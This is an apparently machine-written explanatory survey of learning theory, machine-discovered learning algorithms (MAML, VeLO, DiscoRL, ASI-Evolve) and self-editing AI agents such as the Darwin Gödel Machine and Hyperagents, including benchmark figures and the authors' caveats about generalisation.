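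A weaker result holds without the premise. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. A self-modifying learner therefore can't turn itself into the best learner for every situation. But it can improve in some situations without getting equally worse in others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's result that for every learner that predicts endless sequences, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too. A self-modifying learner that predicts such sequences could keep improving forever without becoming the best possible one.

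The theorem also means that a system can't work out good assumptions by reasoning alone. It has to get them from its designers or from experience with earlier tasks. Even a machine that proves its rewrites useful relies on axioms about its environment.

### The least feedback a learner needs

Simple arithmetic shows how much good assumptions can save. Imagine a task with 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million, all equally likely. Each trial gives the learner one yes-or-no answer. After t trials, there are at most 2ᵗ different records of answers. To be sure of the rule, the learner needs a different record for each one, so it needs at least 20 trials. In general,

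trials needed ≥ log₂(number of possible rules) / bits of feedback per trial

*On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that a learner that makes random choices and only has to be right three times in four can beat this minimum by at most one trial.

If earlier tasks have narrowed the possible rules to 32, the minimum falls to 5 trials, because 2⁵ is 32. The experienced learner can therefore be four times as fast as a beginner with perfect technique, who would still need 20 trials.

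The shortlist becomes a handicap if the true rule is not on it. If each of the five questions splits the full list in half, 32,768 of the original rules still fit the answers. The learner may be certain of one of them, but only because it never considered the rest. If it notices any failure at once and starts again with the full list, it needs 5 trials when the shortlist contains the true rule and 25 when it doesn't. The average is 7 trials if the shortlist contains the true rule 90% of the time. If it does so less than a quarter of the time, the learner would do better to ignore the shortlist.

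Many tasks offer no question that splits the possibilities in half. *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) gives a bound for ordinary computers that also accounts for this. An extreme case is a lock that only one of 2²⁰ keys opens. Each failure rules out a single key, so finding the right one can take up to 1,048,575 trials. With a shortlist of 32 keys, it takes at most 31. The shortlist makes learning about 34,000 times as fast, compared with four times as fast when each question halves the possibilities, so good assumptions help most when each trial reveals little.

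Richer feedback also lowers the minimum number of trials, even if the learning algorithm stays the same. If each answer has 1,024 equally likely values instead of two, it carries 10 bits, and 2 trials could be enough to identify one rule among a million. Students benefit in this way when a teacher explains a mistake instead of just marking it wrong.

### Baxter's model of learning to learn

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) calculates how much experience a learner needs to find good assumptions for itself. The learner's environment is a probability distribution over tasks. In a face-recognition environment, for example, each task might be to tell one person from everyone else.

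The learner begins with many repertoires of possible rules. An outer loop chooses one repertoire for the whole environment, and an inner loop chooses a rule from it for each task. The outer loop tries the repertoires on n tasks drawn from the environment, with m examples of each. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, a repertoire that works well on these tasks will, with high probability, also contain good rules for new tasks from the same environment. More exactly, the average error of its best rule on a new task will be at most a small chosen amount above the average error on the training tasks. The learner then needs fewer examples for each new task because it has fewer rules to choose from.

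Baxter applied this to a neural network with two parts. All tasks share the larger part, which has W weights and turns each input into k features, such as the presence of a curved stroke. Each task also has its own small part, with about k weights, which combines the features into an answer. The number of examples that suffices for each task then grows in proportion to

k + W / n

If k is 10, W is 10,000 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the formula gives these figures:

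| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Once the network has good features, it needs only about 10 examples to learn a new task, a thousandth of what it needed for the first. Training on more of the other tasks can't reduce this number, because the 10 examples are needed to learn the part of the new task that the other tasks don't share.

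The formula gives an upper bound, and Baxter warns in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* that an upper bound alone can't prove that learning tasks together saves examples. He later proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks whose features are yes-or-no values, so learning tasks together does save examples in that case.

He was less sure how many tasks the learner needs. His theorem gives a number proportional to W, or about 10,000 tasks in the example, but this may be far too high. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, a network learned features with several hundred thousand weights from only 400 Japanese characters, and those features also worked for about 2,600 others.

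The result depends on the tasks being related. If they have nothing in common, a repertoire with good rules for all of them must be so large that it saves few examples or none. The training tasks also need variety, as Tripuraneni and Jordan (2020) show in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. For example, a learner trained only to sort objects by shape doesn't need to learn anything about colour.

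Even in a suitable environment, the guarantee covers only the average error across tasks, and an average of 5% could still mean an error of 50% on one task in ten. People also still choose which repertoires the learner can consider. Baxter calls this choice the "hyper-bias" and argues that it is often much easier than choosing the right assumptions directly, because an engineer can specify a large network without knowing which features it should learn.

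### Meta-learning as approximate Bayesian inference

Ortega and colleagues explain what a network with a memory learns to do when it trains on many tasks. Their answer is that it approximates Bayesian inference, a standard method for updating beliefs. A Bayesian learner gives each possible explanation a starting probability, known as its prior. After each observation, it raises the probability of the explanations that predicted it well and lowers the others. Doing this exactly is often far too slow, but training can produce a network that gives nearly the same predictions:

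1. The training program picks a task at random and does not tell the network which one.
2. The network predicts each observation in turn, using its memory of the earlier ones.
3. The program penalises the network more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, clears the memory and repeats the process with new tasks.

The network doesn't know which task it has, so it gets the lowest average penalty by weighting the predictions for each possible task by how likely that task is, given the observations so far. This is what a Bayesian learner does, and the trained network does it through its memory while its weights stay fixed.

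Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After three heads in four tosses, the formula gives a 4/6, or 67%, chance of heads on the next toss. A small network learned to make such predictions, and the pattern of its memory states closely resembled the counts of heads and tails in the formula. Learning how to learn from ten tosses took the network a million tosses of training, in 100,000 sequences of ten.

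The training tasks determine what the network learns quickly. Suppose it had trained only on coins that land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, in equal numbers. After one head, the Bayesian prediction for a second head would be 82%, compared with 67% for a learner that treats every bias as equally likely. But the network would never settle on 50% for a fair coin. It would predict heads with 89% probability whenever it had seen two more heads than tails, even after a million tosses.

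A Bayesian learner is also guaranteed a total penalty at most log₂(1/p) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, where p is the prior probability of the true task. This limit is about 20 bits for one of a million equally likely tasks and 5 bits for one of 32, which matches the earlier count of trials. If p is zero, as it was for the fair coin, there is no guarantee.

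*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on simple prediction and gambling tasks. The trained networks behaved much like ideal Bayesian learners and had a similar computational structure. The theory assumes that the network can represent the ideal strategy and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and it is less likely to hold for complicated tasks.

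Where it does hold, it limits self-improvement. A learner that already makes the ideal Bayesian predictions for a family of tasks can't lower its average penalty on that family by rewriting its learning algorithm again. Further rewrites can still make it run faster or prepare it for other kinds of task.

### When the tasks change

A language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt may work in a similar way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as Bayesian inference learned in advance, which makes it efficient on familiar kinds of task but dependent on the assumptions in its training data. A system that has to acquire many specialised skills will eventually face unfamiliar kinds of task.

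Many theoretical guarantees do not cover this situation. Those in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025), for example, assume that training tasks and new tasks come from the same environment. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption and obtains a bound of the form

extra error on new tasks ≤ √(2σ²D) + terms that shrink with more training data

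Here σ reflects how widely the error can vary, and D measures how much the examples in the new tasks differ from those in training. For errors between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. If D is 0.02, the mismatch can add up to 10 percentage points of error, however many tasks the learner has trained on. If D is 2, the bound allows 100 percentage points of added error, so it guarantees nothing. The learner may still do well, since this is only an upper bound.

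Liu also considers a learner that trains on a broad range of tasks and then must master a narrow group of them. Extra training tasks help little if they are only weakly related to that group, and they can weaken the guarantee. In reinforcement learning, the measure of mismatch between tasks includes differences in how the world responds to actions and in the rewards. Liu's bound on this mismatch includes these differences at every step, so the guarantee can be weaker for longer tasks.

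*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes a network that first reads whole datasets from related tasks and infers from them which prior to use for a new task. The network matched ideal Bayesian predictors even in tests with priors outside the range it had trained on. But a learner in a truly new field may not have datasets from related tasks.

### Which skills would gain most

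A new skill usually shares some structure with earlier ones and also has content of its own. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, give a bound on the error that reflects this division. One part of the error shrinks with data from earlier tasks, but the other shrinks only with examples of the new task. The share of the examples that goes into common structure therefore limits the gain:

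| Share of examples that other skills can replace | Largest possible speed-up in examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Recognising a new alphabet is probably near the bottom of this table, since most scripts consist of similar strokes. Hanson's chemist, who has to know thousands of separate reactions, is nearer the top. If a skill consists of 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 32 equally likely possibilities, a learner needs 5,000 bits of information, whatever its algorithm. A learner that has to see each fact four times could become four times as fast by remembering it the first time, but no faster.

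When a system needs many skills, the ones that share little with the others take up most of the effort. Suppose it has to learn 100 skills that each need 1,000 examples, and that experience with other skills can replace 99% of the examples for half of them but only 10% for the rest. The total falls from 100,000 examples to 45,500, so the whole set is only 2.2 times as fast to learn, even though half the skills are 100 times as fast. Separate copies of the system could learn all the skills at the same time, but the slowest copies would still need 900 examples each.

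## How well do machine-discovered learning algorithms work?

Computers have discovered learning algorithms that beat the best human-designed ones on many video games and some small training tasks. Finding such an algorithm usually takes far more computation than using it once, and its advantage often shrinks on tasks unlike those used to discover it. In nearly every case, people wrote the program that discovered the algorithm (the "outer loop"), and that program did not modify itself.

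### Starting weights that adapt quickly

MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, finds its starting weights by repeating four steps:

1. The program picks several tasks and gives each one a copy of the current starting weights.
2. Each copy takes one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples from its task.
3. The program measures how well each adapted copy does on further examples from the same task.
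4. It shifts the starting weights in the direction that would have made the adapted copies better.

In one test of MAML, each task was to reproduce a wave with its own height and timing from only five or ten points. A network trained on all the waves together in the ordinary way ends up near their average, which is almost flat and matches none of them. Starting from MAML's weights, a network reproduced most of a new wave after a single gradient step, including stretches where it had no points. In a test on photographs, the network was given one example of each of five new kinds of object and then classified about 49% of further pictures correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

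Researchers have since applied MAML widely, for instance to groups of drones in *MW-MADDPG*. But in 2019 Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found that accuracy barely fell when the inner loop could change only the network's last layer. Most of the benefit came from visual features the network already had. A year later, Yonglong Tian and colleagues got better results on the same kind of test by training a network in the ordinary way and adding a simple classifier. On these tasks, MAML mostly supplied useful knowledge rather than a quicker way of learning.

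### Networks that learn in their memory

RL², which two groups developed independently in 2016, removes gradient descent from the inner loop. The learner is a network with a memory, and it attempts the same new task several times in a row. At each step it receives its current observation, its previous action and the reward for that action. Its memory carries over from one attempt to the next, but its weights stay fixed. After the last attempt, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts. The program then clears the memory and picks another task. Because the total includes every attempt, a network can get more reward by exploring early and using what it finds later.

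*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* uses a learner of this kind in a game with 49 covered tiles. The network gains 1 point for uncovering a red tile and loses 1 for a blue one. It also gains 10 for the last red tile and loses 2 for choosing a tile again. To do well, it must use the tiles it has uncovered to guess where the other red ones are.

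DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. It trained in a simulated 3D world where objects combine according to hidden rules, with about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. In new tasks that people had designed, the agent worked out the rules within a few minutes, about as quickly as human players.

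Those minutes cover only the inner loop. The outer loop took billions of practice steps, and every test took place in the same simulated world. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues point out that the Adaptive Agent did not acquire a general learning algorithm that would transfer to something as different as Atari. Language models have since gone further in one respect. They learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in context, without an outer loop that people built for that purpose. DeepMind's later game-playing agent, SIMA 2 (2025), is built around a language model.

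In both RL² and the Adaptive Agent, the network changes its behaviour as it learns a task, but it cannot change its learning procedure because its fixed weights encode that procedure.

### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the part of training that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a small network to do this. It trained other networks faster than standard optimisers did when those networks resembled the ones it had been trained on. When the researchers changed one simple function inside the network being trained, the learned optimiser stopped working.

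Luke Metz and colleagues at Google tried to solve this problem with scale in *VeLO* (2022). They trained one optimiser on a huge variety of small training problems, using about 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. On about half of 83 test problems, the resulting optimiser, which needs no step-size tuning, trained networks more than four times as fast as Adam, a standard optimiser, with a well-chosen step size. But it did badly at reinforcement learning, and it lost its advantage on networks with more than roughly 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, so it offers no advantage for training large language models.

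A year later, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on a separate benchmark and disputed even its successes. In their tests, VeLO did need tuning and was no faster than competing optimisers. Doubts about learned optimisers remain, but training one now takes much less compute. In 2025, Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues trained an optimiser called Celo in 24 hours of GPU time and reported that it beat tuned standard optimisers on a range of problems it had not been trained on.

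VeLO speeds up the training of other networks. In 2021, Metz and colleagues had tried something closer to self-improvement. They started with a population of randomly initialised learned optimisers and let them train one another without any human-designed optimiser, although people still wrote the rule that decided which optimisers to keep. Progress was slow at first and then accelerated as the optimisers improved.

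### Searching over programs and loss functions

A learned optimiser is a network whose workings are hard to read. Other researchers search for ordinary code. AutoML-Zero (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues, begins with empty programs. Each program has three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from the result. The search repeatedly copies one of the better programs, randomly changes the copy and tests it on small tasks. Starting from basic mathematical operations, it rediscovered linear models, then a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent, and then several refinements that researchers had found by hand. Its best program classified small photographs with about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search reinvented old ideas more than it improved on current ones, and it was hard because working programs could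 be as rare as one in 10¹² even for simple tasks.

A later search by Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google (2023) started from a known optimiser instead of an empty program. It used about 3,000 chip-days and found Lion, a rule of a few lines that Google adopted in one of its advertising systems. Lion seemed much faster than Adam on some tasks. In 2025, however, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues carefully tuned and compared about ten optimisers, including Lion, for training language models. The best sped up training by only about 10% on models with 1.2 billion weights, less than on smaller models. If this pattern holds, a better optimiser alone won't make large language models learn several times faster.

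Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a search over loss functions for agents that play games. Each loss function is a graph of mathematical operations that turn inputs, such as past rewards, into a single number. Researchers can read the graph and work out why an algorithm does well. To save computation, the search tries a new algorithm on harder tests only if it passes an easy one, and it starts from human-designed algorithms such as DQN, the network that learned Atari games from 920 hours of play. These savings let Google Research run the search on ordinary processors. One of the two algorithms the paper highlights is DQN with a small added penalty that discourages overestimates of reward, and finding it took little computation partly because most of it already existed.

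### An update rule from toy worlds

Most reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from their present situation. This prediction helps an agent judge an action before the final result arrives. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an outer loop could find a substitute for value functions on its own.

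In Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an agent outputs the probabilities of its possible actions and 30 numbers with no predefined meaning. A second network acts as the update rule. It processes a stretch of the agent's experience from the last step back to the first, then outputs how much more or less likely each action should become and targets for the 30 numbers. Gradient descent moves the agent towards these targets. The outer loop adjusts the update rule so that agents earn more reward after many such updates.

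The update rule receives rewards and the agent's outputs, but not the screen or the list of possible actions. It can therefore train agents for completely different games.

Oh and colleagues used 15 toy environments to discover the rule. Most were small grids with objects to collect, and the rest were chains of choices in which the first choice determined the final reward. The rule beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on most of them. The 30 numbers had come to encode future reward, although nothing in the design required this. New agents trained with the rule on Atari outperformed people on 14 games. The rule still did worse than A2C on Atari overall, and people had to choose settings such as the step size for each new game.

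*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied why the rule did worse on unfamiliar games. Training it on more kinds of grid helped, but five grids that people had designed to be instructive produced a better rule than 64 random ones.

Jackson and colleagues' method, GROOVE, chooses the grids automatically. It trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, and favors grids where the learned rule falls furthest behind. Surprisingly, this worked better than comparing the learned rule with a perfect player. Jackson and colleagues suggest that comparison with a perfect player makes some grids look useful when they are too hard for any algorithm to learn. GROOVE beat LPG on 39 of 57 Atari games and lost on 17, but it was still worse than the best human-designed algorithms.

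Discovering LPG took little compute compared with VeLO. The original version took 24 hours on 16 TPU cores, and Jackson and colleagues reduced this to 3 hours on one graphics chip. Neither figure includes the time new agents need to learn each Atari game.

### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) moved discovery from toy worlds to full-scale games. Its method, DiscoRL, works much like LPG. A large population of agents plays many games at once, and all the agents learn from a shared meta-network, which sets their targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. The outer loop estimates how each small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' later rewards, then adjusts it to increase them. Once discovery ends, the meta-network stays fixed and trains new agents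 from scratch.

The agents again make predictions that have no preset meaning, some about the current situation and some about each possible action. Some rose before large rewards, and others indicated how undecided the agent would be later.

The researchers discovered two rules. The costs in the table come from a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

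| Rule | Tasks used for discovery | Agents | TPU cores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | 128 | 1,024 | 64 hours |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, 16 ProcGen games and 30 DMLab tasks | 206 | 2,048 | 60 hours |

Each rule took less than three days to discover because many cores ran in parallel. On a single core, Disco57 would have taken about 7.5 years and Disco103 about 14.

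The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps in each of 57 games, or about 34.2 billion steps in total. That is as much experience as three full training runs per game, or 171 runs in all. If the new rule halved the experience that a run needs, it would take 342 further runs to save as much experience as discovery used. That is a lot of runs for one laboratory but not for a whole field that shares the rule, and Google DeepMind has released Disco103 for anyone to use.

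On Atari, agents that learned with Disco57, a machine-discovered rule, averaged 13.86 across the middle half of their results, on a scale where the human tester scores 1. This was reportedly higher than any published human-designed rule had achieved. Disco57 was also faster in wall-clock time than MuZero, a strong planning agent from DeepMind.

The outer loop had tuned the rule on the same 57 games used for this score, although the agents themselves were new. The agents also practised for 200 million steps per game, at least 900 hours of play at normal speed, so the high score doesn't mean they learned from little experience.

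The tasks that had no part in discovery are better evidence:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGen, games whose levels a program generates | Beat published methods | Better, but used for discovery |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a complex dungeon game | Third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition | Better |
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

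Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better everywhere else, so a wider range of discovery tasks produced a more general rule. This agrees with the theory that varied training tasks help. Disco103 is also a clear advance on LPG, which transferred to new games but usually performed worse than human-designed algorithms. The rule carried over from game to game, but every agent still had to learn each benchmark from scratch.

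Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, calls the work on DiscoRL impressive but does not think it means AI will soon be designed without human guidance. He argues that the space of possible rules, which people designed, does not include a radically different kind of reinforcement learning. The outer loop also improves the rule through many small adjustments, which he thinks are unlikely to lead to boundless innovation. DiscoRL can't rewrite its outer loop, so a better rule for playing games does not help it find the next rule.

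### Tests outside the original benchmarks

Disco103 has had mixed results in other researchers' hands. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained new agents on six human-made games with Disco103 and with DQN, an algorithm more than ten years old. Higher scores are better, and the figures are averages over five agents:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
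| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six. The test was small, and its conditions were very different from those in the *Nature* paper. The agents had simple networks, read the console's memory instead of the screen in the four Atari games, and practised for 4 million steps instead of 200 million. The result suggests that the rule's advantage depends on the size of the agent or the amount of practice, but it doesn't refute the original scores.

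Gaspard also tried to discover a new rule without any human-made games, using 16 environments made of random neural networks. Discovery took about 616 hours of GPU time and 225 million steps. The resulting rule improved on its untrained starting point in all 26 games he tested it on, but it lost to DQN on all six human-made ones. A rule can evidently learn something general from random environments, though one run can't show how good such a rule might become with more training.

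*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 in cooperative games where the agent's partner was also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points. When the trained agent then played with an untrained version of its partner, it scored 0.12 points less than before training. Much of the agent's apparent progress therefore came from the partner or from habits that worked only with that partner. With eight times as much practice, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm for teams.

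In a cooking game, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li call their findings laws, which is too strong for results from a few small simulations. But their method of swapping partners is useful, because a learner's score can rise without the learner improving.

### Language models as algorithm designers

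Lehman suggests that language models might search more creatively than methods that make small mathematical adjustments, since they can write code and draw on existing research. It is hard to tell how much better they are. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

Language models can also fit their advice too closely to a few tasks. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates practice problems in which an AI system must discover an algorithm, each with hidden test tasks. It also describes a system that improves the instructions given to the algorithm designer. After working on a single problem, that system told the designer to aim for robust generalisation, but it also included target scores for the Atari games Breakout and Freeway and recommended particular network sizes. This advice would be of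 little use for a different kind of problem.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest attempts so far, covering the search for better training data, network architectures and learning algorithms. In each round, a language model reads notes on earlier attempts and relevant research, then writes a new program and explains the reason for it. The system runs the program, and a separate component analyses the results and saves the lessons for later rounds.

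For architectures, the starting point was DeltaNet, a human-designed network that processes long texts more cheaply than a standard language model does. ASI-Evolve produced 1,350 candidates in 1,773 rounds. It tested them as small networks first and trained larger versions of the promising ones. Of these, 105 beat DeltaNet, and the researchers trained five at full scale, with 1.3 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

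| Architecture | 8 tests used in the search | 6 held-out tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human-designed) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Evolve design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. Most of their design's gain came from tests used to guide the search. On the held-out tests, it gained only 0.25 points, while another of the five designs gained 0.66. Differences this small may also be partly luck, since Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original over all 14 tests.

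The researchers also started the search with about 150 notes from 100 papers on similar architectures. By their own classification, about half of all the designs came from these notes, 38% came from the system's earlier experiments, and 10% were new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, only 7% were new ideas. ASI-Evolve's designs may also be slower to train than human ones, even when they are more accurate, because the system does not write the low-level code that makes a network run efficiently on a chip.

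The results for data and learning algorithms are better evidence about learning speed, because the models being compared had equal amounts of training. ASI-Evolve devised ways of cleaning web text, and a model trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text averaged 44.1% over 18 tests, compared with 40.2% for a model trained on the same amount of the original text. The cleaned text raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, from 27% to 46%, but slightly lowered scores on several other tests, including tests of common sense.

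The system started its search for learning algorithms from GRPO, a common way of training language models to reason. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The search also started with notes from 10 recent papers, and it ran for 300 rounds. One discovered algorithm compares the answers in pairs instead, and randomly ignores some of the words with the strongest influence on training so that the model doesn't rely on a few keywords. Ten discovered algorithms beat GRPO on a small model, and three of them gave consistent improvements on a larger one.

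After 250 training steps, the best algorithm scored 31.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20% for GRPO. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain is three or four more correct answers. On OlympiadBench, a much larger set of problems, the gain was 5 points. These results suggest that the new algorithm improves the model more per training step, but they don't show how many steps GRPO would have needed to reach the same scores.

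ASI-Evolve improved other models, but not the language model that designed the changes. It kept notes from each round, so later designs could build on earlier ones, but the search procedure the researchers had written did not change. To improve the next search, someone would have to train a new language model with the discovered methods, then check that it designed better algorithms.

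## What happens when AI systems rewrite their own code and instructions?

AI agents that edit their own code have more than doubled their scores on some programming tests. In one experiment, a system that had learned to improve agents for two kinds of task could also improve them for a third, where its original version nearly always failed. The language model's weights stayed fixed in all this work, and people wrote the tests used to choose which edits to keep.

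### The basic loop

A scaffold consists of ordinary code and text, so a language model can edit the scaffold it runs in just as it edits any other program. Most self-editing systems repeat four steps:

1. The system picks an existing version of the agent.
2. A language model reads that version's code and past results, then changes the code.
3. The changed version attempts a set of test tasks.
4. The system records the score and keeps the new version if it meets some standard.

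For example, an agent that often damages files by rewriting them whole might give itself a tool that replaces a few lines at a time.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early example. The system starts with a short program, the improver, which takes some code and a measure of its quality and asks a language model for better versions. The improver is also code, so it can take itself as input. STOP scores each improver by how much it improves solutions to other problems, on the assumption that a program that is good at this will also be good at improving itself. With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average over several rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse.

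### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the loop to improve a coding agent. The system relies on tests instead of the original Gödel machine's proofs. The first agent was deliberately simple, consisting of a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

In each of 80 rounds, an agent studies the record of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier versions, even if it scored worse than its parent. High-scoring agents with few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance because a change that doesn't help now may make a useful one possible later.

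On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent solved 50%, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long texts and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in language model fees.

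Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never edited anything. The other had no archive, so each agent built on the latest version, whether or not it was any good. The full system beat both. The comparison with the fixed editor matters more for self-modification because it suggests that agents that had become better at coding also made better edits.

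Later systems changed parts of this design. According to Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the results of all an agent's descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a problem.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at editing itself because editing an agent is a coding task. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at changing its own code. The system could not edit the prompt that people had written to tell a language model how to study a failure and choose the next improvement.

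In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta and several universities made this part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two components. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper. The meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. It starts with almost no guidance, since its first prompt is only an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also look up earlier results and see how many rounds remain.

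The system keeps an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and picks parents at random with probabilities in proportion to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring)

where m is the average of the three best scores so far. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.27. The system is therefore nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, which it has not yet explored.

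On Polyglot, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs:

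| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, after people adapted its fixed prompt to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, with no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
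| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review greatly exaggerates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and tossing a coin between "accept" and "reject" would have scored about 0.5. The human-designed reviewer is a more meaningful comparison. It scored 0.630, so the median hyperagent got eight more of the 100 test papers right. The hyperagent also scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted, but that difference was not statistically significant on either task.

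The robot result is also modest, though it shows some generalisation. During the search, agents wrote rewards only for walking forward, but in the final test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. With the human-designed reward, which was based on height, the robot learned to stand tall, while the hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump.

The agents' methods had changed as well as their wording. Early versions of the paper-reviewing agent got vague advice, such as "be rigorous", while later versions worked through checklists and explicit rules for rejecting a paper. For the robot task, the system built up notes on which variables the simulator accepted, and these notes stopped its reward functions from crashing.

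A run of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens. About 33 million of these were used to make edits, and most of the rest were used to test paper reviewers.

### Does a better improver help with a new kind of task?

The system may have scored higher on paper review only because it had found a good paper reviewer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it had also become better at improving agents by moving it to a task it had not seen before, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

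They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing the ones whose descendants had improved most. They then let each meta agent make 50 new task agents and measured

improvement = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

The best new agent was the one that did best on a separate set of validation problems. The meta agent could not change during the 50 rounds, so the result depended on what it had already learned about making improvements.

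A hyperagent brings both its meta agent and its task agent to the new domain, and either could help. The experiment therefore also tested each one separately:

| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
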